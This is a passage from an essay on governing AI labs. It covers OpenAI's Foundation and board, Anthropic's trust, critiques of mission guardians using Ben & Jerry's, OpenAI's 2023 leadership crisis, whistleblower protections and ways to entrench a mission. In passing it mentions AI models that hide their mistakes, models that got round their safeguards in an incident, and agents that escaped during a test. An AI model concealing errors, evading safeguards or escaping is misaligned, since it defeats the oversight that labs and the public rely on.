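A two-thirds shareholder vote can dismiss up to three of the nine directors in any twelve months. How hard it is for other shareholders to win that vote depends on whether the Foundation's ordinary shares count in it. If they do, and the Foundation opposes the removal with the 26% it held at the restructuring, about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7 ÷ 74) would have to vote for removal. Any other holder with more than about 7.3% of the company could then block it by refusing, and Microsoft held around 27% at the restructuring.

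The share of other shareholders' votes needed to remove a director falls as OpenAI sells new shares. If the investors who put in $122 billion in March 2026 bought only new stock, the Foundation's stake shrank from 26% to about 22%, and roughly 86% of the other votes would be enough. But even removing three directors a year would achieve little, because the Foundation would choose the replacements and the other shareholders would gain no seats.

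The OpenAI Foundation's directors are thus much better protected from investors than Anthropic's trustees were before the listing. Both groups choose their own successors, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board and so oversee themselves. Anthropic's trustees are separate from the company's directors but, unlike the Foundation's directors, do not answer to an attorney general for the mission.

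### Fried and Reiter's case against guardians

Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that guardians may also do too much, and can be "worse than useless".

1. A company sells shares to people who want a return, then lets other people decide how much of that return to give up.
2. Investors cannot replace these guardians, who choose their own successors.
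3. Benefit to society is open-ended in a way that profit is not, so nobody can design a pay package that rewards guardians for delivering it.
4. Guardians therefore have neither a boss nor an incentive to keep them on course. They may give in to founders, staff and investors, or they may pursue a cause of their own at any cost.
5. When they overreach, investors lose money and fight back, and the guardians can end up with the opposite of what they wanted.

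Fried and Reiter call that last outcome "double trouble". Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company from Vermont.

To buy Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Unilever agreed to give the company a board of eleven directors. Unilever appointed two of them. The other nine chose their own successors and could be removed only at the request of a majority of the nine. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for protecting its brand. Unilever kept control of everything else, including the finances and the choice of chief executive.

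For twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, because the closure would have devastated the local economy. In July 2021, the board had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew the licence of the firm that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because that firm also sold it in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Unilever objected. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel, and the board told NBC that the sentence did not reflect its position.

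More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone had held $111 million of its stock. Avi Zinger, the Israeli licensee, whose contract was about to run out, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent ownership of everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew brand names, even though the board had set out to end those sales.

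The board sued Unilever in 2022, settled, and sued again in 2024. Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in June 2025, and by the end of that year it had moved its ice cream brands into a separate company.

Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman in 2023 as the second failure. According to their summary of the paper, the directors nearly wiped out the investors, lost their own seats and may have made OpenAI less safe, since several researchers with a reputation for caution later left to start competitors. Anthropic, their third case, has so far avoided a similar crisis, perhaps because its stockholders could dismiss its guardians.

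### How much three cases can carry

Two failures in two attempts are too few to show that such arrangements usually fail. If only 22% of them were bound to fail, two failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05), so we cannot rule out that three-quarters of them would work. Ben & Jerry's arrangement also lasted 21 years, longer than many corporate mergers, while the other failed after four. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well indefinitely at other firms.

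The sample is this small partly because of how they define it. They leave out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which are controlled by mission-driven bodies but have no outside investors. They also leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk, because their controlling bodies have missions closely aligned with investors' interests. The exclusions are reasonable, since we can learn little about conflicts between mission and investors from companies that rarely face them. But they limit the argument to companies where that conflict is sharp from the start. At an AI lab, how sharp it is depends on the decision. Investors would also want to prevent a disaster, but they might not want a three-month delay over an unexplained fault.

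The damage to Unilever is real, but its size is uncertain. Fried and Reiter report that the company lost almost $10 billion of stock market value shortly after the announcement. Unilever published disappointing results in the same days, and the headline of the news story they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive resigned, but the Reuters headline they cite mentions a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The lawsuits and the pension funds' sales are much easier to connect to the board's decision. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes, which is relevant when weighing the paper's account.

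Another possible explanation for why the mission suffered is that the guardians in both cases had enough power to start a fight but not enough to win it. Unilever could hand the Israeli business to Zinger because it, not the guardians, controlled the company's money and managers. OpenAI's directors could lawfully dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff stay. This explanation suggests that guardians need more power, or at least a better idea of how much they have. Fried and Reiter come close to this view in a footnote, where they suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may not have understood the limits of their power.

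The point about accountability holds despite these objections. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott had nothing to do with the company's historical mission of sustainable farming and support for nonprofits, and that the founding documents called for that mission to be "nonpartisan". If so, the directors replaced the mission they were supposed to protect with a cause of their own. A guardian who answers to nobody can do the same at an AI lab. But that doesn't mean guardians should answer to investors, since they could answer to somebody else who cares about the mission.

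### What a failsafe protects, and what it removes

Fried and Reiter call Anthropic's failsafe a "kill switch" and expect any company that adopts guardians in future to copy it. They think it will work mostly through deterrence, because trustees who know they can be dismissed will avoid reckless fights. They accept that it also makes trustees more likely to do too little.

If a supermajority can easily overturn the guardians' decisions, the trust can protect the mission only when little money is at stake. Nobody will organise a supermajority over a decision that costs $10 million, but people will do it when the guardians hold back a product worth tens of billions, which is the sort of decision the guardians are there to make.

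A higher threshold for ending the trust helps, but an outsider would also want to know who could block the vote. If ending the trust took 85% of the votes, holders of just over 15% could save it. That share is good protection if a foundation with the same mission holds it, but hardly any if it is spread among a thousand investment funds.

A waiting period would do more. Voters could end the trust only after six months' public notice, with written reasons, and the trust would keep its powers in the meantime. That would give the testers the three more months they want to understand the hidden mistakes, and give everyone time to calm down. The drawback is that reckless trustees could do a lot of damage in six months; OpenAI's crisis in 2023 lasted only five days. A court could deal with that risk by suspending trustees who had acted in bad faith or outside their purpose, without abolishing the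 trust.

Fried and Reiter also raise a problem that no failsafe addresses. If only one or two labs have guardians, rivals will take up whatever profitable work those labs refuse. This argument holds for some dangers, because the public gains little from one lab's refusal if another company releases the same risky model a month later. It is less convincing for a leading lab, whose delay means that everyone gets the capability later, and for dangers that arise inside the lab, such as agents that escape during a test.

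### The complaint that the trust is too weak

Other critics think Anthropic's trustees have too little power. A company spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)". The prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but that is a weak complaint by itself, because shareholders at ordinary companies cannot either. They elect directors who can, and NDTV Profit notes that the trust's influence works through the board in the same way. The seventh seat is a better reason for concern, because it stops the trust from acting through the board when founders and trustees disagree. Five of the founders are not directors, but Dario and Daniela Amodei are, and the founders' committee is unlikely to approve a new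 director chosen to dismiss one of them.

The other serious problem is a lack of expertise. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Generalist trustees might not notice that a director has misread a test result, even if they can notice one who lies or takes bribes.

The certificate entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain key board actions that might materially affect the business, according to an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. It is unclear from the article whether releasing a model counts as one of these actions. Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and managers on critical decisions, particularly those about AI's risks and effects on society. However, managers are free to ignore this advice, and they decide which questions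 to ask.

Anthropic usually replies to such criticism that stability is a strength. After OpenAI fired Altman, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Israel said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that "stability is a key", but she thought a repeat was possible.

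There is a good argument that a modest trust that lasts may do more for the mission than a powerful one that collapses the first time anyone uses it. Anthropic's outside lawyers described the trust in 2023 as "a kind of modest experiment", and modesty alone is no reason to condemn it. But the features that reassure investors also worry people who want the trustees to be able to stop a dangerous release. So far outsiders can see only a series of appointments, and Anthropic could strengthen its case by describing even one decision that the trustees changed.

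Gadinis is more hopeful about the listing, telling La Nación that a public company will face more questions and will answer many of them, partly to win investors' trust. That should help with questions investors care about, but fewer investors will ask how often the trustees meet the safety team.

### Who should appoint

Reformers could give the public its own members on the board or the trust. The United States tried something similar at Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, where for decades the president appointed five of the eighteen directors. These appointees were a minority, they changed as the politics changed, and they did not prevent the accounting failures that became public in 2004. Government appointees at an AI lab could also help a president who wanted to use the company's models for surveillance or war. Public members chosen by lot, as juries are, would be harder for a politician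 to control, but they would need months of training and their own advisers, and managers could still overwhelm them with detail.

Having several outside institutions appoint the body's members looks more promising. Thomson Reuters has trustees who protect the independence of its news service, and judges from the European Court of Human Rights help to vet new ones. An AI lab could let a national academy of sciences, a consumer organisation and an association of safety researchers each fill one seat for a single six-year term. Trustees who could not be reappointed would have little reason to please the institutions that chose them, and no single institution could control the body.

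Having outside institutions choose trustees would also answer Fried and Reiter's best point more directly than a failsafe does. The directors of Ben & Jerry's elected one another, so nobody outside the group could correct them when a new chair took the mission in a different direction. Outside institutions could decline to choose another trustee like the last one, and they would have no financial reason to object to caution.

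Universities and academies also have weaknesses when they choose trustees. They take money from AI companies, and a committee of eminent people tends to choose other eminent people. They may put little effort into the choice, because they get no credit when a trustee does well. Each institution should publish what it receives from AI companies and explain how its chosen trustee fills a gap in the body.

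OpenAI could adopt this without giving up the Foundation's control. The Foundation could let outside institutions choose two additional directors who, like Kolter and Christiano, would sit only on the Foundation's board. The other directors could easily outvote them, but the two would not owe their seats to their colleagues.

Publishing the terms of appointment is the cheapest reform and the least ambitious. For Anthropic, one plain document should set out:

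- the exact vote needed to change or end the trust, and whose shares count;
- who can take a trustee to court, and for what;
- how a trustee can lose the seat;
- which decisions the trustees must hear about in advance;
- every past amendment, with its date.

Publishing the threshold would let outsiders notice a change like the one from three of five seats to three of seven, and ask about it before the new rule took effect, though it would not make any trustee braver or better informed. A company might object that publication would help a hostile investor plan a campaign. That objection is weak at Anthropic, because the founders already decide general votes and listed companies routinely publish comparable rules about their boards.

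Anthropic's trustees could easily test outside nominations with the trust's empty seat. They choose new trustees themselves, so they could ask an association of AI safety researchers for three names and promise to appoint one of them. Anthropic would not have to change its certificate of incorporation.

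## Pressure from staff, investors, legislators and campaigners

People who cannot appoint directors can still force a board out. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and its largest investor did this within five days, even though the nonprofit board answered to no shareholders and had the legal power to fire its chief executive. Most of the pressure outsiders might use to hold a board to its mission is of the same kind.

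### Five days in November 2023

On November 16, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, Helen Toner, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, signed a document dismissing a fifth, Sam Altman, as chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision the next day, giving Altman's lack of candour with the board as the reason and naming Mira Murati interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the sixth director, was removed as chair but was supposed to keep his job. He quit the same day, and three colleagues followed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

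Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Its first statement was friendly to the board, saying Microsoft "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien 2023), but that support lasted only about two days. McCauley later testified, according to Piedmont Exedra, that directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive of both.

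On Sunday the board stood by its decision in a second statement, again without examples. The board also replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman and all of OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the directors resigned. Field puts the final count above 750. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too.

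On Tuesday, November 21, the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it evidently had some say in who sat on it. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Nadella testified in 2026 that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two. He described their input as suggestions.

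### Why the directors did not explain themselves

The directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to defeat it if he found out. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He put it into a 52-page memo and sent it as a disappearing email to only Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley. He said in his deposition that if Altman had known about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

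Because the board acted in secret, nobody outside it was ready to defend its decision to fire Altman. The Wealth Advisor reports that Nadella was pulled out of a meeting to hear the news and never got a full explanation. The directors had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor or customer. They also had not heard Altman's side or looked at his personnel file, according to Toner's testimony in Field and Lopatto's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

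The evidence was also hard to publish. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked several of her accounts with the people they concerned. Toner testified that Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" the firing, and that Murati never told her own team how much she had contributed to it. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati complained that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in another part of the same live blog. Both women may be right, since the process looked untrustworthy partly because Murati, the main witness, would not vouch for it.

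The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary. WilmerHale found that the old board's first statement was accurate and that the directors had acted within their discretion, though in a hurry and without expecting to destabilise the company. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

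The summary also denies that the decision arose from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That is hard to reconcile with the trial testimony that false statements about a safety review were part of the pattern that worried the directors. Both could be true if the board no longer believed what Altman told it about products in general but was not trying to stop any particular one. The public cannot settle the matter without the full report. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that this silence worried her more than the directors' departure.

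### The amoral drift argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, uses the revolt as its main example of how staff and technology partners can pull a lab away from its mission. Labs cannot pay for scarce researchers and computing power entirely in cash, so they pay partly in claims on future profits. The chapter calls the recipients "superstakeholders" because they want growth, like shareholders, but can also halt the company's work. A company's legal form cannot protect its board from their threats to withdraw labour or servers.

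When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, employees had a share sale coming up. The sale went through in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, but during the crisis outside investors were pulling out of such sales and considering valuing the shares at zero. Microsoft's hold on OpenAI was just as strong. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

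Some of the testimony fits less well with a financial motive. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed the letter because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care less about safety. Sutskever said he had not been worried about his shares. In the letter, the signatories accused the directors of undermining the mission. The wording proves little, because people with a fortune at stake are good at finding principled reasons, but a person committed to the mission could well have had Campbell's reason for signing.

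According to Sutskever, Toner told executives during the crisis that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit's directors may lawfully take that view, and those who do are hard to sway by threatening the organization's survival. The staff's threat to leave was still very effective because Microsoft had offered to hire them. The researchers would have continued the same work at a company with no such mission, and the board would have lost control of that work without stopping it.

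The case shows that staff and a supplier can overrule a mission board when they act together, but not that profit motivated them. Employees without shares might also have rebelled against directors who refused to explain themselves. The chapter describes its account of the episode as speculative. Fried and Reiter blame the guardians for the same events, and both readings could be true, because a clumsy board is easier to overthrow.

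No one has yet seen how staff would treat a board that held back a dangerous model. Suppose the directors delayed a model that hides its mistakes a week before a share sale that would make hundreds of employees rich. The staff would have as much money at stake as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but this time they could read the testers' report. Some would still sign a letter against the board, though perhaps fewer than the roughly 700 who signed in 2023.

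The chapter suggests that a lab could grant employees more shares if it met safety targets over three years, as judged by an outside body. In a hypothetical case, an engineer will receive 1,500 shares if the lab meets its target and 1,000 if it doesn't. The shares are worth $100 each, and rushing out a model would miss the target but raise the price to $120. An engineer with no other shares would have $150,000 in shares if the lab waited and $120,000 if it rushed. An engineer who already owned 10,000 shares would be better off if it rushed, with $1.32 million rather than $1.15 million. The scheme would therefore influence recent recruits more than the senior people who could lead a revolt. It also does nothing about harms that appear after the three years.

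Another suggestion is for the company to borrow money and pay people in cash. Lenders could agree to forgive the debt if the company kept to its mission, or to convert the debt into shares if the founders abandoned the mission. The chapter's own objection is that few investors would lend on such terms, and a frontier lab needs tens of billions.

### What staff can do for the mission

Employees have won at least one clear victory against OpenAI. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up his shares in the company to be free to criticise it. Hetzner reported that after the exit agreements became public, Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed" and that the threat to take back shares should never have been in any document. OpenAI then released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. The company could hardly defend the practice once the agreements were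 public, and ending the practice cost it no revenue.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar staff from criticizing the company over risks, to provide an anonymous route to directors and regulators, and not to punish staff who go public after other routes have failed. OpenAI had set up an anonymous hotline that March.

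California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars AI labs from punishing safety staff for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Staff can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or managers with power over the problem.

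Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports, and their responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them. A board that has received a written warning can no longer argue that nobody told it, so such a report could be the plaintiff's best document in a *Caremark* oversight claim.

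The law does not protect someone who goes to a journalist. A sales engineer who comes across a bad test result has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected lawbreaking but not every danger. After the Hugging Face attack, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman about OpenAI's security. They demanded that no employee suffer for reporting unlawful or harmful activities, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Such a letter makes retaliation more embarrassing but gives employees no new right to sue.

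Staff who press for safety are badly organised compared with those who backed Altman in 2023. Altman's supporters threatened to leave together unless a stated condition was met, and they had jobs waiting. Safety researchers have mostly resigned one at a time, and each departure leaves fewer people inside who would object to the next decision. Campbell, for example, left after OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024. A conditional pledge would be stronger than separate resignations. Employees could agree to stop work on a release that the safety committee had voted to halt, and a lawyer could hold the signatures until 200 people had signed, so that nobody had to go first. Managers would know about the pledge before they were tempted to overrule the committee.

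### Investors and their votes

Investors can refuse to buy shares, sell the ones they have, question directors in private and vote at annual meetings. Refusing to buy is their strongest option at a private lab, but large investors have mostly used it to protect themselves. SoftBank, for example, set funding terms that pushed OpenAI to restructure rather than to be more cautious.

At listed companies, shareholders can put resolutions to a vote. In 2024 they asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI, and both proposals failed. Such resolutions are usually only advisory, and the founders of both companies can vote them down.

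Published vote totals understate outside support when a controlling shareholder opposes a resolution. Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, so a resolution he opposes can get at most 39%. One that gets 20% has won 20/39, or about 51%, of the votes he does not control, but newspapers would report a four-to-one defeat. Campaigners should publish the second figure next to the first, since a director who cares what big pension funds think will understand its significance.

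Voting against a director is a more pointed criticism than voting for a shareholder resolution. Directors at Alphabet and Meta stand for election every year, and the companies must publish the votes for each. A safety-minded investor could oppose the chair of the committee that oversees risk and say why. Anthropic's public shareholders could do the same, though the founders would outvote them. OpenAI's outside investors could not, because they do not elect directors.

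OpenAI's plan to go public gives investors some influence before they own shares. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) urged the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share sales, to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. One of the article's complaints is that the scope of the Foundation's power over safety decisions is undefined, which Not For Private Gain has also criticised. Investors may dislike that power because it could cost them money, while campaigners want the Foundation to use it more. Both groups would benefit from a published definition of its scope.

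### Legislators, campaigners and the press

Legislators can demand documents, call witnesses and change the law. On May 8, 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) told Altman that it was investigating whether money from nonprofits was inflating the value of companies in which the nonprofits' executives or directors held stakes. Its chairman, James Comer, asked for a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee and for all conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, with a deadline of May 22.

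Comer's letter relies on press reports, mainly one in The Wall Street Journal that Altman had proposed OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, at a price that would have raised the fusion company's value more than sixfold. Some employees avoided the Slack channel set up to discuss the proposal because they feared their messages would end up in court. The letter was only a request, though the committee can issue subpoenas. The request was a good one because outsiders need the conflict policies to judge whether Altman's recusals were proper. It would be even more useful if the committee published what it received.

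Four days later, ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings with special care. Montana led the group, joined by West Virginia, Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska and Oklahoma, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing". They also argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI shares, because they hold pooled funds that would include the company after it listed, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). The attorneys general were concerned with pensions rather than benefit to humanity, but the SEC can delay a listing by asking questions, which gives the company a strong reason to answer.

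After the Hugging Face attack, a Republican and a Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing on how the models had got round their safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner (House Homeland Security Committee, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Interest from members of both parties makes a serious inquiry more likely.

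Journalists and campaigners have almost nothing they can withhold from a lab, so they succeed by giving evidence to somebody with more power. The Journal's article on Altman's investments appeared on April 16, and within four weeks both the House committee and the ten states had acted on such reports. Campaigners' clearest success, keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control, also depended on two attorneys general. A campaign group with a small budget should therefore probably spend less of it on general publicity and more on documenting one question that an official can ask.

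### Pressure that a director feels

A company can come under heavy pressure without any of its directors worrying. The table shows roughly who bears the burden.

| Pressure | Cost to the company | Cost to a director |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | The money | Usually none |
| Threat of a mass walkout | Its ability to work | Possibly the seat |
| Official letter to the chief executive | Lawyers' time | Little, unless it asks about the board |
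| Large vote against a named director | Little | A public count of investors who want them gone |
| Public hearing with a director as witness | Bad publicity | Hours of questions under their own name |

The House committees and the 15 attorneys general all addressed their letters to Altman. None wrote to Taylor, who chairs both boards, or to Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. A legislator who wanted to know whether the directors had done their job could write to ask Kolter when he first heard that agents had escaped from a test, and what he did that week. Kolter himself would then be responsible for any refusal to answer.

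In 2023, people who wanted Sam Altman back at OpenAI put personal pressure on its directors. During the negotiations, a company lawyer warned Helen Toner and her fellow directors that they could be breaching their duties to investors if OpenAI collapsed, according to *Ex-OpenAI board member Helen Toner reveals Sam Altman drama* (2024), which repeats a Wall Street Journal report. Toner understood him to mean that it was "illegal for us not to resign immediately", and called this an intimidation tactic. Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Vinod Khosla publicly blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

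Personal pressure on directors is acceptable in itself, since they accept a public trust and can expect questions about how they carry it out. It should concern what they did in office, not their families or beliefs. This restraint is practical as well as moral, because the directors most willing to vote for caution often have the least to lose financially by leaving, and a campaign that makes the whole board miserable may drive them out first.

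### Preparing a board for a revolt

OpenAI's directors had a written record in 2023, but they couldn't use it. It was long, second-hand and confidential, and even Shear, the interim chief executive they had chosen, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. A board in this position needs a few incidents that it has checked with the people involved, and an account of them that it can publish within hours. It should also hear the chief executive's answer. If it fears interference, it could put the chief executive on paid leave during a short inquiry. Staff might revolt at that too, but an investigation with an end date is harder to call a coup than a dismissal.

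The board also needs lawyers who work for it and not for the company's managers. Sutskever testified that his colleagues had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". Experts consulted for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) put more of the blame on poor governance. Better advice would still have helped when the company's lawyer raised duties to investors. The board's own counsel could have replied in writing the same afternoon that the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's purpose. Directors should choose that counsel before a crisis and make sure that managers cannot block payment of its fees.

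A communication plan has to cover the first weekend hour by hour. Before the announcement, the board should know who will phone the main investor, who will speak to staff and which questions it will answer. Microsoft's friendly first statement suggests that the board had not lost its support from the start. Telling Nadella an hour early, with two or three verified examples, might not have kept him on the board's side, but the risk of a leak in one hour is small. In January 2024, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), drawing lessons from the affair for other boards, still called the reasons for the clash "speculative and vague".

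Allies among the staff are the hardest to secure and probably matter most. Toner said that executives who had given the board screenshots and spoken of "psychological abuse" later tried to minimise what they had told it, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*. They had good reason to be afraid, since they would still have to work for Altman if he won. Before it acts, a board should ask such people what they are willing to say under their own names, and should appoint an interim chief executive only if that person has agreed to defend the decision in front of the staff. If nobody agrees, the directors learn that their plan may fail while they can still change it.

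Directors can build some of this trust long before a crisis by meeting the safety team regularly without managers in the room. Employees who have met the directors several times and seen them act on a warning have some reason to wait for the evidence before they sign a letter.

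## Binding directors who have not yet been appointed

When OpenAI registered as a charity in California in August 2017, its directors were Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Christopher Clark, according to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Only Altman is still on the board. New directors get the powers of the people they replace but may not share their reasons for caring about the mission. Even if every director is sincere today, other people will probably hold most of the seats in ten years, and they will be able to change whatever the board can change now.

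The remedy is entrenchment, which means making a rule hard for later directors or shareholders to change. OpenAI's early bylaws, attached to the same form, entrenched almost nothing. The nonprofit's members elected and removed directors, amended the bylaws and voted on changes to the certificate of incorporation. The directors were the only members, so no one else had a vote on the mission.

### How the word "safely" came and went

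A mission can weaken without anyone repealing it. American charities describe their mission on their yearly tax form, and Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's wording from 2016 to 2024. The 2016 version included helping the world "build safe AI technology". In 2018 OpenAI dropped a passage about sharing its plans openly. The word "safely" first appeared on the form for 2022, which described the mission as building AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The word stayed on the form for 2023, but on the form for 2024 OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

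Deleting "safely" from the 2024 form did not change any director's legal duty. The certificate is the binding document, and its 2015 purpose clause did not contain the word either. An April 2020 amendment introduced the present purpose, which Not For Private Gain quoted as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The 2024 form repeats that wording, and "safely" had been on the form for only two years. The change therefore looks less dramatic than it did to a scholar of nonprofit accountability, who wrote in The Conversation that it signalled OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety.

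The article in The Conversation argues more convincingly that boards are hard to hold to account for safety when their stated mission doesn't mention it. But at least one official reads safety into OpenAI's mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission with the phrase "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". That wording would help in an argument with OpenAI's lawyers, though a later attorney general might read the mission more narrowly.

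OpenAI's contracts with investors changed more than its tax-exempt status did. In 2019 OpenAI announced that all investors and employees of its new commercial arm had signed agreements putting its Charter first, even at the expense of their own stakes. It said it was committed to the mission "legally and personally", however the world evolved. A warning to investors on the first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) put the duty to ensure "safe" AGI ahead of any obligation to make a profit. After OpenAI replaced that structure in October 2025, the mission took precedence only in safety and security decisions. Many of the investors and employees who had signed the agreements stood to gain from relaxing that priority. The two attorneys general, who were not parties to the agreements, did the most to preserve part of it.

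### Six tools

Each of these tools gives somebody besides the current directors a part in keeping the promise.

| Tool | Who enforces it | How a hostile later board could undo it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter clause that needs another body's consent | The consenting body | Fill that body with allies, or move the business somewhere the clause does not reach | Slower deals, and perhaps a lower share price |
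| Contract with an outsider | The outsider, in court | Persuade the outsider to cancel it, or break it and pay damages | Legal fees, and less freedom to deal with surprises |
| Veto share held elsewhere | The holder of the share | Win over the holder, or find a route that needs no vote | The holder's staff and lawyers, and the risk that it blocks a good change |
| Purpose trust with a named enforcer | The enforcer | Withhold money and information, and wait for a friendlier enforcer | Fees for trustees and the enforcer |
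| Undertaking signed by every new director | Whoever it names; otherwise only public opinion | Stop asking new directors to sign | Some good candidates will refuse |
| Preset trigger, such as a duty to publish reasons | Shareholders or a veto holder | Make sure the triggering event never officially happens | Embarrassment, and some loss of secrecy |

### Consent rights at OpenAI

Paragraph 7 of the California Attorney General's memorandum lists six things that OpenAI Group cannot do without the OpenAI Foundation's written approval:

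- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its certificate that states the mission;
- sell the company or material assets;
- issue more Class N shares, the special shares that let the Foundation appoint directors;
- create other shares that vote on directors, with exceptions for one class of stock;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder in particular.

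The last item covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", so OpenAI Group could not escape it by merging into a new company with a weaker certificate. The rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety matters appears to be in the same article as the mission, judging by the citation in Not For Private Gain's 2025 analysis. If so, the Foundation would have to approve removing it. But the consent rights do not protect OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it, because that promise is in the Charter, not the certificate.

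A consent right also protects the mission better when the body that holds it is independent of the board. Suppose there is a 30% chance that OpenAI Group's board turns against the mission over the next twenty years, and a 30% chance that the consenting body does. If these events are independent, the chance that both happen is 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the same people sit on both bodies, the risk stays at 30%. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so OpenAI's risk is much closer to 30% than to 9%.

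Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, called consent rights necessary but "far from sufficient", because a PBC's directors may choose profit over purpose whoever appoints them. Consent rights cover rare, formal events like a sale, so they would not stop a board from cutting the testing budget every year or releasing a model that hides its mistakes. Dorff and Whitmer therefore wanted someone independent, either the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts, to be able to enforce the mission itself.

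### The shares the Foundation may give up

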